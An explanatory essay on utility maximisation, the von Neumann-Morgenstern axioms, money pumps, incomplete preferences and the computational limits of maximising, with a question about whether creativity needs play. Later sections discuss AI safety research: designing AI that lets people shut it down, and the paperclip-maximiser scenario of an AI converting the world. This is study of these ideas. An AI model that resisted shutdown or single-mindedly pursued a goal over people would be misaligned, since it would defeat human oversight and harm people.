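# Can an Agent Be a Pure Utility Maximiser, and Does Creativity Need Play That Does Not Optimise?

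## What the two questions ask

A utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Economists use the idea to model consumers and firms, philosophers use it to explain what makes a choice rational, and AI researchers use it to describe programs that pursue goals. The first question is whether any agent, human or artificial, could do nothing but maximise utility. The second is whether original thought depends on play, meaning doing things for their own sake without trying to get the most out of them. The questions are connected because if original thought needs play, and a perfect maximiser cannot play, then a perfect maximiser would never have an original thought.

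### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. An agent rarely picks an outcome directly, though. She picks an action, and chance has a say in what comes of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* therefore defines the expected utility of an action as a weighted average:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

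Here A is the action, o stands for each of its possible outcomes in turn, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. To maximise is to choose the action with the highest total, or any one of the tied actions if several share it.

A composer with a free afternoon can finish a commission or tinker with a broken synthesiser. She is sure to manage the commission, which is worth 10 to her. Tinkering has a 2% chance of yielding something worth 1,000 and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected utility is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and a maximiser tinkers. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected utility would be 5 and she would finish the commission. The two options break even at 1%. Maximising is thus compatible with taking long shots. At 2%, a maximiser who faced this choice every day would be right, by her own numbers, to tinker every time, even though she would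 get nothing on 49 afternoons in 50, on average.

The choice depends on the relative distances between utilities as well as their order. If the composer valued a success at 400 instead of 1,000, she would still prefer success to the commission and the commission to nothing. But tinkering, with its 2% chance of success, would now have an expected utility of 8, compared with 10 for the commission, so she ought to finish the commission. The unit and the zero point make no difference. If every utility in the original example were doubled and then increased by 5, the expected utilities would change from 20 and 10 to 45 and 25, and tinkering would still be the better choice.

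Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today take it to measure preference, so a higher number means only that the agent prefers one option to another. Someone who would rather give to charity than dine out is therefore maximising utility when she gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a study of how an agent's preferences and beliefs cohere, which sets aside whether the preferences are good. The theory allows a composer to assign a utility of 1,000 to a peculiar hum. It is less clear that everything a person cares about can be measured on one scale. The encyclopedia gives the example of comparing an ascetic monk's life with a happy libertine's. There may be no right answer as to which contains more good, but assigning a utility to each means ranking one above the other or treating them as equal.

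### Three things "purely utility-maximising" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three uses of expected utility. It can be a theory of how people should decide, a theory of how they do decide, or a way of predicting their choices that may get their psychology quite wrong. An economist who uses it only for prediction can call someone a maximiser without claiming anything about how she thinks. Much of the dispute over pure maximisers comes from confusing such modest claims with much stronger ones, so it helps to have a name for each.

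An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as maximising some utility function, whatever goes on inside it. The next section covers a theorem that gives the conditions choices must meet for such a function to exist. A calculating maximiser works out the expected utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest. A single-goal maximiser has one utility function that governs its every choice and process, and it never revises that function. If the composer were a single-goal maximiser, the figures of 10 and 1,000 would follow from a valuation she held all her life, and that valuation would govern her daydreams as strictly as her decisions.

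An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A composer who goes by hunches might happen to tinker whenever the odds are better than 1% and work whenever they are worse, so her choices look like maximising even though she never calculates. A composer who tries to calculate but does so carelessly may make choices that no utility function fits. One who calculates perfectly every afternoon may still lose interest in electronic music and change the value she puts on everything, in which case she calculates but has no single goal. Someone with one lifelong goal could pursue it by following a rigid timetable, without ever calculating.

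So an answer on one reading does not carry over to the others, and neither does the evidence. Facts about how long a calculation takes are evidence about calculating maximisers, while experiments in which people choose inconsistently are evidence about as-if maximisers. If an agent changes her mind about what is worth having, that is evidence against her being a single-goal maximiser, but she can still be a calculating one if she goes on calculating with the new utilities.

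### What counts as play

Play is activity that an agent takes up freely and for its own sake, often with self-made rules or unnecessary obstacles. This definition draws on writers who were concerned with different things and disagree on some points.

In *Homo Ludens*, the Dutch historian Huizinga (1949) examines the place of play in culture. He describes play as a free activity that stands consciously outside ordinary life, absorbs the player completely, brings no material profit, and keeps to its own rules and its own limits of time and place. Players can be serious, and they want to succeed. Huizinga counts the tension of trying as part of play, whether the player is a baby reaching for a toy or an athlete in a contest. He objects to explaining play by its usefulness. He complains that theories treating play as practice, rest or a way to let off energy all assume it must serve something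 other than play, and that none of them accounts for the fun. He even writes that "play is irrational". He seems to mean that no purpose outside play explains why anyone does it, which is a weaker claim than that players choose badly.

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) gives a tighter definition for games in *The Elements of Sport*, and it has four parts. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole or a runner crossing a line first. It has permitted means of reaching that goal. It has rules that forbid the most efficient means, so runners may not cut across the infield. The players accept those rules just because doing so makes the activity possible. Suits condenses this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He observes that outside games, people would think it irrational to put needless obstacles in their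 own way, and that "there is a rule against it" is about the worst reason for avoiding a short cut.

Suits uses an example to explain why games are not absurd. He imagines Smith, who wants to get from A to C for a concert and cannot see why anyone would support a rule against going through B, the quickest way. Jones supports the rule because he wants to get from A to C without going through B, and to do it before Robinson does. He has little interest in being at C. Smith is confused because he mistakes the race for an ordinary journey. Suits also suggests that people play games because games are "new things to do" and call on abilities that ordinary life has no use for, such as a good golf swing.

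Neither account is much help with a turtle. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, found earlier definitions of animal play vague and prone to read human feelings into animals, and he replaced them with five criteria, all of which a behaviour must meet in at least one respect:

1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears: some part of it does nothing for the animal's present survival.
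2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version of the same behaviour, for instance by being incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or early in life.
4. The animal repeats it in a similar but not rigid form.
5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free from serious stress or competing urges.

By this test, a young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington was playing when she grabbed old shoes and shook them as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them. Burghardt also counts doodling and cooking an elaborate dinner as play. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, a recent paper on captive animals, still uses his definition.

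Burghardt's first criterion concerns present survival and sensibly leaves open whether play has later benefits. Schulz's encyclopedia entry *Play* (2025) loosely defines play as the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs. It reports that kittens raised with toys and kittens raised without them grow into equally good hunters, and that the function of play is still in dispute. Defining play as useful would settle this report's second question without examining the evidence.

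Under this definition, whether the composer is investing or playing depends on why she turns the dials, even if her actions look the same. She is investing if her reason is that a 2% chance of 1,000 is worth more than a certain 10. If she turns them because she likes finding out what will happen, she is playing, even if the result turns out to be worth 1,000.

### Three senses of "non-optimising"

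People who say that play does not optimise may mean that it has no objective. For example, a composer might turn a synthesiser's dials without aiming for any result or thinking one result better than another. They may mean instead that the player adopts an arbitrary objective for a time, as when the composer spends a morning trying to make the synthesiser sound like a kettle and then drops the aim. Or they may mean that the player is deliberately inefficient, as when the composer writes a tune on a piano with only three working keys, even though there is a fully working piano beside her.

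These can occur separately in practice. With the kettle, the composer is optimising, perhaps fiercely, towards a goal she will soon drop. With the three keys, she may be looking for the best tune they allow. Suits's games always have an objective, and they are non-optimising because they ban the easy way to reach it. Only the aimless turning of dials is entirely free of optimisation, and Huizinga's tense, striving player is doing something very different.

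The same ambiguity turns up with machines. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave an AI coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island, with no assigned task or score, and let thirteen copies run for thirty hours each. They wanted to know whether the agents would fall idle, invent a task and optimise it indefinitely, or do something more like play. One agent ringed a monument of its own making with eight blocks and set out to hop all the way round without touching the ground. That is a needless obstacle and an arbitrary goal, so it is non-optimising in two of the senses, but it is certainly not aimless. (The agents' starting files described them as curious and easily bored, so the researchers had not left them entirely without direction, although they also ran five copies without that description.)

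### Creativity

Creativity here means the capacity to produce things that are both new and valuable. Many philosophers also put a condition on the producer. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) describes the standard view as requiring that the product be original, that it be valuable, and that it come from an intentional process. Velcro meets all three requirements. In 1941 the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral noticed how burrs clung to his trousers and wondered whether he could make an artificial version. Roughly eight years later he had two strips of cotton that gripped each other with hooks and loops. Currie and Turner want to drop the third requirement because they think biological evolution is creative too, even though it has no intentions. The originality and value requirements also have critics. Han van Meegeren's imitation Vermeers, for example, were not artistically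 original, but painting them seems to have taken a lot of creativity.

The philosopher Margaret Boden sorts creativity by what it does to a "conceptual space", roughly the range of possible solutions to a problem. Currie and Turner illustrate her three kinds with Velcro. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, such as the burr and man-made materials. Exploratory creativity searches within the space, as when Velcro's inventor, de Mestral, found that cotton wore out quickly and switched to nylon. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, as Velcro did for anyone who later designed a garment with a fastening. Currie and Turner admit that there is no obvious answer to how much change counts as transformational. Transformational creativity matters here because a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and this kind of creativity introduces outcomes that nobody had considered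 when assigning them.

### The two arguments

The case against pure maximisers runs from the limits of calculation and of fixed goals:

1. A pure maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, as measured by one utility function that it never revises.
2. To choose in this way, an agent must work through its options, their possible outcomes, and a probability and a utility for each outcome.
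3. No agent with limited time and memory can do that except in small and tidy problems.
4. Agents that learn also come to conceive of options and outcomes they had not thought of before, and they change their minds about what they want, so no function fixed at the start covers everything they will have to choose between.
5. Therefore no real agent is a pure maximiser.

The third premise is aimed at the calculating maximiser and the fourth at the single-goal maximiser. (The physicist David Deutsch, among others, holds that people create their goals instead of starting out with them.) None of the premises is about the as-if maximiser. To cover it, the argument would need a further premise that real agents' choices fit no utility function.

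The case for play starts from an old idea about where new things come from. Currie and Turner trace it to Donald Campbell and Karl Popper: creative work consists of blind trials followed by selection, as when a songwriter fills a notebook with hundreds of haphazard lines and keeps a few. Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Original thought produces things that are both new and valuable.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which steps lead to something really new, so no measure of success chosen beforehand can be relied on to guide the search for it.
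3. Original thought therefore needs unguided variation, which is to say attempts that the agent does not pick for their expected success.
4. Play is what supplies such variation, and nothing else supplies enough of it.
5. Therefore original thought needs play.

The argument here depends mainly on the fourth premise, and on what its defender means by "non-optimising". The songwriter's haphazard lines suggest activity with no objective. Schulz speculates that play helps thought in a rather different way, because made-up problems, however frivolous, may give people a structure in which to form hypotheses and plans. On that account, the player needs an objective, though an arbitrary one, and benefits from pursuing it.

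Even if both arguments succeed, showing that a pure maximiser would be unoriginal requires the further premise that a maximiser cannot play. Jones's trip from A to C is a reason to examine that premise closely, because he turns down the quickest route and still gets exactly what he wants.

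## From consistent choices to a utility function

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which patterns of preference make an agent an as-if maximiser. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a lottery with only one possible outcome.

### The axioms

The theorem has four conditions, or axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives them in roughly this form:

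1. Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, she is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if she prefers X to Y, then for any lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, she prefers a p chance of X (otherwise Z) to a p chance of Y (otherwise Z).
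4. Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and she prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

An agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

A coin toss can illustrate independence. Suppose a composer prefers writing a string quartet to writing a jingle, and a coin toss will decide what she works on this month. If it lands tails, she will score a film. She should still prefer the quartet to the jingle on heads, because the film score on tails is the same either way and gives her no reason to switch.

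Continuity excludes outcomes that matter infinitely more than others. If she prefers $11 to $10, and $10 to going deaf, there must be some chance of deafness small enough that she would accept it for the extra dollar. People accept a small risk of serious injury when they cross a busy road to save a dollar. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which uses the four axioms to evaluate language models, notes that continuity rules out lexicographic preferences, in which even the smallest amount of one good takes priority over any amount of another.

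### Reading a utility off a choice

Suppose the composer could spend next year on an opera, a string quartet or jingles, and prefers them in that order. The unit and zero point of the scale are arbitrary, so give the opera 100 and the jingles 0. To find the utility of the quartet, offer her a choice between the quartet for certain and a gamble that gives her the opera with probability p and the jingles otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is 0.9 and the quartet when p is 0.4. Somewhere in between she switches. If she is indifferent at 0.7, then

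U(quartet) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

This number limits her other choices. If she can have either a 50% chance of the quartet or a 40% chance of the opera, with jingles otherwise, the expected utilities are 35 and 40, so she has to choose the chance of the opera. The same result follows without mentioning utilities. She likes the quartet exactly as much as a 70% chance of the opera, so a 50% chance of the quartet is as good to her as a 35% chance of the opera, which is worse than a 40% chance. If she chose the chance of the quartet anyway, no utility function would fit her choices.

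The proof of the theorem treats every lottery like this. Completeness means that she has an answer to each question, and continuity means that there is a switching point. Independence lets her replace an outcome inside a lottery with a gamble she likes equally well, and transitivity lets her make one replacement after another. She therefore likes every lottery on these outcomes, however complicated, exactly as much as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and she prefers the lottery whose matching gamble has the higher chance of the best outcome.

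The quartet has a utility of 70 because of what the composer prefers, so that number cannot explain why she prefers it to the jingles.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences do or should meet the axioms. The usual argument that they should is that an agent who breaks them can lose money and get nothing in return. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean in 1955 offering a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige, so her preferences form a cycle.

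She starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 more to return to the full professorship. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer the same swaps again.

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could stop this. She would see that once she held the associate contract, she would pay to return to the full professorship. Accepting the associate contract would therefore leave her where she began, but poorer, and she prefers the assistant post to that. She would make the first swap and refuse the second.

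Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to leave the full professorship as it is and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she refuses that as well, for the assistant post. She works backwards again. She would accept the assistant post if he offered it. Refusing the associate post would therefore make her an assistant professor, and she would rather be an associate, so she would accept the associate post. This means that refusing to pay the $20 would make her an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor, even after paying $20. So she pays to keep a post that she already had and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

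Each step makes sense given what she wants, so Gustafsson blames her preferences rather than any one choice. He doesn't think it matters that few people ever meet such a dean, because he holds that whether someone is rational cannot depend on which situations she happens to face.

### Preferences with gaps

The argument against circular preferences is strong, but the case for completeness is much weaker. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses a standard example, the choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law, where someone might think neither is at least as good as the other. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen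 and Handfield think such cases are everywhere in ordinary life, and complain that the orthodox theory gives no guidance in them.

An agent who prefers neither of two options isn't necessarily indifferent between them, even if she would choose one when forced to. She may instead have a gap in her preferences, and Thornley has a test that distinguishes the two. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar.

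Let A be the clarinet career, A+ the same career with an extra $100 a year, and B the career in law. She prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank either against B. No utility function can represent these preferences. Since she prefers neither A nor B to the other, it would have to assign them the same number, and likewise for A+ and B. A and A+ would then have the same number, even though she prefers A+.

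Two utility functions together can represent her preferences, even though no single function can. Suppose one gives most weight to music and assigns 8 to A, 8.1 to A+ and 4 to B, while the other gives most weight to money and assigns 3, 3.2 and 9. She prefers one career to another only when it scores higher on both. A+ scores higher than A on both functions, but B ranks last on the first and first on the second. The 2026 paper proves that a family of utility functions, usually an infinite one, represents incomplete preferences that meet suitable conditions.

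Choice data can hide gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for training AI systems generally have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. The data will therefore look complete even when people cannot compare some answers.

Gaps seem to make an agent exploitable. Suppose she has A+ and someone offers her B for it. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she might accept. The same person then offers her A for B. She does not prefer B to A, so she might accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the clarinet career without the extra $100, which she could have kept by doing nothing.

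Unlike the professor, she could have refused either trade without going against her preferences. Thornley proposes that such agents never take an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up A+ for B, she refuses A and keeps B, which she does not consider worse than A+.

Thornley argues that the rule cannot make her act against her preferences, provided that she knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose that she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and that the rule excludes Y because it is worse than X. The rule hurts her only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, so both options were worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and kept X.

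The first of those conditions is demanding. Suppose she gives up A+ for B and the law firm unexpectedly closes, leaving her with A or a call-centre job that she likes less than A. Both are worse than A+, so the rule excludes both, and she would do better to drop the rule.

### Whether capable agents have to maximise

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict how capable AI will behave. Roughly, they argue that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. A sufficiently capable AI will avoid this, so it will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from "a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In another statement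 of the view, from a list Thornley compiled, the writer suggests as homework taking an agent whose choices seem to break the theory and working out how to pump money from it.

Thornley replies that no theorem supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losing money. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that never do worse than an alternative and sometimes do better, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so took any ordering without circles to be a full ranking.

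That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that someone can reject. Gustafsson offers one for completeness. He first objects to rules like Thornley's on the ground that once the agent has given up A+, it is a sunk cost. He assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what is still possible from there. By that standard, taking A instead of B is rational, since she prefers neither. If the two trades together are a mistake, the mistake must have been giving up A+, because after that she might end up with something worse and could not end up with anything better. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent avoids a step that has a possible downside of this kind and no upside.

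He then shows that a cautious agent can be made to pay. Suppose that she has the clarinet post and knows that she will get up to four offers, in this order:

1. Pay $1 to keep the clarinet post and end the matter.
2. Pay $2 to keep the clarinet post and end the matter.
3. Swap the clarinet post for the law post.
4. Swap the clarinet post for the law post, and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the clarinet post without paying anything. But she might accept or refuse offer 4, since she does not rank the two posts and a dollar's difference doesn't change that. So if she refuses offer 3, she might end up with the law post and a dollar less, and she has no chance of anything she prefers to the law post. As a cautious agent, she would therefore accept offer 3. This means that at offer 2 she is choosing between the law post and keeping the clarinet post at a cost of $2, and again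 she might choose either. So if she refuses offer 1, she might end up paying $2, and she has no chance of anything she prefers to paying $1, so she accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar.

But she could refuse all four offers without going against any of her preferences. If she follows Thornley's rule, she can count on herself either to do this or to take the law post outright. Once she has refused the law post when it was free, she will not pay for it, and once she has refused to pay $1, she will not pay $2. The disagreement is over whether an agent may let past refusals guide what it does now. Gustafsson may be right that an ideally rational agent would not. But his conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction about what capable systems will do. That prediction does not follow if a capable system could keep a record of the offers it has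 refused and act on it, and Gustafsson's argument gives no reason to think it could not. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they have no force against an agent with gaps in its preferences. The argument against circular preferences does not assume completeness.

However, the rule an agent uses matters a great deal. Wentworth once argued that an agent can safely refuse to trade between mushroom and anchovy pizza in either direction, keeping whichever it has. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell retracted this and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to choices that are worse by the agent's own standards. An agent that refuses every trade that is not a clear improvement does make such choices. If it has A and could swap it for B, and then B for A+, it will refuse the first swap because B is not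 clearly better than A, and so miss A+.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids both problems by having the agent compare whole plans. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, chooses freely among the rest, and remembers which plans it has discarded. An agent with A sees that going through B to A+ beats staying put, while one with A+ sees that going through B to A is worse. Petersen proves that such an agent never chooses a plan that is worse than another it could have followed and, under stated conditions, extends the result to cases involving chance.

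One objection to such rules is that following them fills in the gaps in an agent's preferences. After she has swapped A+ for B and refused A, she looks like someone who prefers B to A+ and A+ to A, which is a complete ranking, so enough choices might turn her into an ordinary maximiser. Petersen replies that what an agent picked is different from what it was free to pick. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off towards the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He also proves that none of the gaps close unless the agent comes across options it had not known about, and that some sets of options remain unranked however many new ones it finds.

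Incomplete preferences cause other problems. Suppose a coin toss gives her the clarinet career on heads and the law career on tails. A different gamble on the same toss gives her law with an extra $100 on heads and the clarinet with an extra $100 on tails. The second gamble looks better, since it offers the same chances of the same careers with more money. But however the coin lands, she will not prefer the second gamble's outcome to the first's, because she will be comparing two different careers. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the second gamble all the same. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer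 some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. An agent with complete preferences can keep both principles, so incomplete preferences make choosing under uncertainty harder to systematise, even if they need not cost the agent any money.

Incomplete preferences may also have a practical drawback. Thornley wants to use them to build AI systems that will let people switch them off. Such a system would have no preference between some outcomes in which it shuts down and others in which it carries on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions developed for this purpose greatly reduce performance. If he is right, developers might avoid incomplete preferences even though they are safe from money pumps. But that choice by developers would not prove that capable agents have to maximise.

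Bales is also critical of the original argument. According to Harris's summary of the paper (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility is enough to predict what it will do. The third point would remain a problem even if every money-pump argument worked.

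### The triviality problem

The theorem does not limit what counts as an outcome, so an outcome can be a complete history of everything that happens to the agent and everything it does. For any agent with a fixed policy, meaning a rule that determines what it does after any history so far, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it follows that policy throughout and 0 to all the others. The agent then gets the highest possible utility by following its policy, so it maximises this utility function.

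The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this argument against the idea that money pumps show advanced AI will pursue goals. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to twitching. The professor who paid the dean $60 also maximises a function, one that gives 1 to the history in which she goes round the circle and pays. The musician with gaps in her preferences can be a maximiser in this sense too, if she has a fixed way of choosing between unranked careers. Thornley's claim that no utility function fits her holds when the outcomes are careers, but a function over entire histories can fit what she does.

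This does not contradict the theorem. The professor cycled through three contracts and returned to the first. If outcomes are histories, she never returns to the same outcome, because holding the full professorship after paying $60 differs from never having left it. So calling an agent an as-if maximiser means little until someone specifies what its utilities are assigned to.

Utilities could be limited to depend only on how the world is at a given moment, but this would exclude too much. Under this limit, a utility function could fit the professor's trades only if it ranked having the same job and $60 less above having both. We could easily check whether she really likes being poorer, for instance by leaving $60 on her desk. But the limit would also rule out preferences about how things come about, which many people have and game players always have. In Suits's example, Jones wants to get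 from A to C without going through B, and you can't tell from a snapshot of him at C which way he came.

Gustafsson sets a looser limit. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it is irrational for someone who has a contract at a given price to care whether they could have had it for less, so the professor cannot escape by appealing to that difference. But Jones has an intelligible reason to care about his route, since without the rule there would be no race. Under this limit, the consistency conditions rule out some choices again and still allow for games, but applying it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which nobody can read off behaviour alone.

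Another approach is to ask whether a description in terms of goals predicts behaviour better than a simpler one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests this on simulated systems moving around a small world, comparing predictions that treat a system as heading for a goal with predictions that treat it as a device reacting mechanically to what is in front of it. A path that looks purposeful may follow from a rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does would do badly in this test, because nobody could write it down without already knowing the agent's behaviour.

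Finally, the limit may come from how agents develop. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and argues that agents still face pressure to become goal-directed, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training is one plausible source of this pressure. If developers reward a system for the results it achieves, going round in circles earns it less reward, so training will tend to remove the habit. This seems right, but the effect depends on what developers choose to reward. A system rewarded for taking the scenic route would learn to take it, and would fit a utility function just as well.

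### A playful as-if maximiser

None of the four axioms is about what an agent should like, so none excludes liking to play. Suppose the composer prefers an afternoon of playing with the broken synthesiser to an afternoon of paid work, and prefers the work to a wasted afternoon. Let the wasted afternoon have a utility of 0 and the work 10. If she is indifferent between the work and a two-thirds chance of playing, with a wasted afternoon otherwise, then playing has a utility of 15, because two-thirds of 15 is 10. As long as her other choices are consistent with these numbers, she is an as-if maximiser. She is one in more than the trivial sense, because the numbers rule out many choices she might have made. For example, if the chance of playing were 60%, she would have to choose the work.

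She may have no aim once she sits down at the synthesiser. Her utility of 15 for the afternoon describes how she ranks it against others, and she need not pursue that number while she turns the dials. If she prefers writing a tune on three working piano keys to writing a better one on all eighty-eight, the inefficiency is part of what she ranks highly.

An agent, including a playful one, can therefore be a pure utility maximiser in the as-if sense. Whether real people's choices are consistent enough is a question for experiments. A player could fail to qualify if, for example, she couldn't rank the synthesiser against the piano, and still couldn't after someone tuned the piano. But the gap in her preferences would disqualify her, not her play, and a person who never played at all could have the same gap between two kinds of work.

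## What it takes to calculate the best action

A calculating maximiser, unlike an as-if maximiser, has to work out which action is best while there is still time to act. It lists its options, predicts the possible outcomes of each, weights each outcome's utility by its probability, and compares the totals.

### Where the steps grow

Suppose the composer wants the best tune of sixteen equal notes, using the twelve notes of an octave. She has 12^16 options, or about 185 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion tunes a second would need almost six years to check them all, and doubling the length of the tune squares the number of options. The list also leaves out anything she has not thought of.

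Predicting how people will react to each option greatly increases the amount of calculation. If twenty people hear a tune and each either likes it or doesn't, there are 2^20 possible patterns of reaction, just over a million. An agent choosing a tune needs a probability for each pattern. If the listeners react independently, twenty probabilities are enough, because the agent can calculate the probability of any pattern from them by multiplication. If the listeners influence one another in complicated ways, the agent may need a million probabilities for every tune, as well as a utility for every pattern.

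A choice between two options can also require too much calculation. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes a complaint by the decision theorist Leonard Savage about someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows. The digit follows from the definition of π, so she would have to compute it, even if that cost more than the prize.

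Comparing the totals is the easy step. She needs only one pass through the list, unless two totals are so close that she has to work them out more precisely.

### Heylighen's argument

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that these difficulties cannot be overcome for any realistic goal. He criticises a well-known scenario in which a very intelligent AI cares only about making paperclips and converts the whole world, including people, into paperclips. He thinks no such agent could work.

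He first argues that a utility function is hard to write down. Someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability, sustainability and many other things. Even with a list of 24 criteria, nobody could say what number expresses a product's elegance, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. People are also unaware of many of the values they rely on. And the effects of a decision depend on a vast number of variables, which nobody can assess one at a time because they interact.

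Then he counts. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. If a language model writes an answer of 500 words and picks each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, it has 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible answers. In the world outside, where there is no limit to what could happen next, the number of sequences has no bound at all. Heylighen calls this the frame problem: an agent cannot examine everything that might be relevant, so it needs some way of ignoring most of it. (The name originally belonged to a narrower problem in logic, which was how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone.)

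Living things cope, he says, because evolution has given them many separate mechanisms that reject bad options on the spot. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out the consequences of swallowing it. No part of the animal adds these reactions up into one number. Language models avoid the explosion of options in a similar way, by choosing the next few words from those that are plausible given human writing.

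An agent guided only by its utility function would have no such filters, so it would have to consider every possibility. Heylighen imagines such an agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to list hurricanes, termites, tree roots, software bugs and so on without end, find the best remedy for each, and check how the remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal to stop the termites, for example, would bring rust. Faster computers would not help, because even a computer made of every particle in the universe could not get through the possibilities. He concludes that maximising a realistic utility function is "physically uncomputable".

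He adds that forcing a language model to consider only what serves one measure would make it less creative. The model would rule out in advance lines of thought that did not directly contribute to that measure, so it would do worse even at its own goal.

### Why a large count proves little

Many problems have an astronomical number of possible answers and a quick, exact way to find the best one. Suppose the composer is walking to a concert and has to cross three rivers, each with a north bridge and a south bridge. The walking times in minutes are:

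| From | To the next river's north bridge | To the next river's south bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 4 | 2 |
| First river, north bridge | 3 | 6 |
| First river, south bridge | 7 | 4 |
| Second river, north bridge | 6 | 2 |
| Second river, south bridge | 1 | 4 |

From the third river, the concert hall is 3 minutes from the north bridge and 5 from the south.

She doesn't need to add up all eight routes. She can reach the second river's north bridge in 4 + 3 = 7 minutes by one way and 2 + 7 = 9 by the other. She can forget the 9-minute way, whatever comes later, because any route that begins with it would be quicker with the 7-minute start. In the same way, she finds that the second river's south bridge takes 6 minutes at best. She uses these two times to work out the best times for the third river's bridges, 7 minutes for the north and 9 for the south. From those, she finds that the quickest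 route to the hall takes 10 minutes, crossing the first two rivers by their south bridges and the third by its north bridge.

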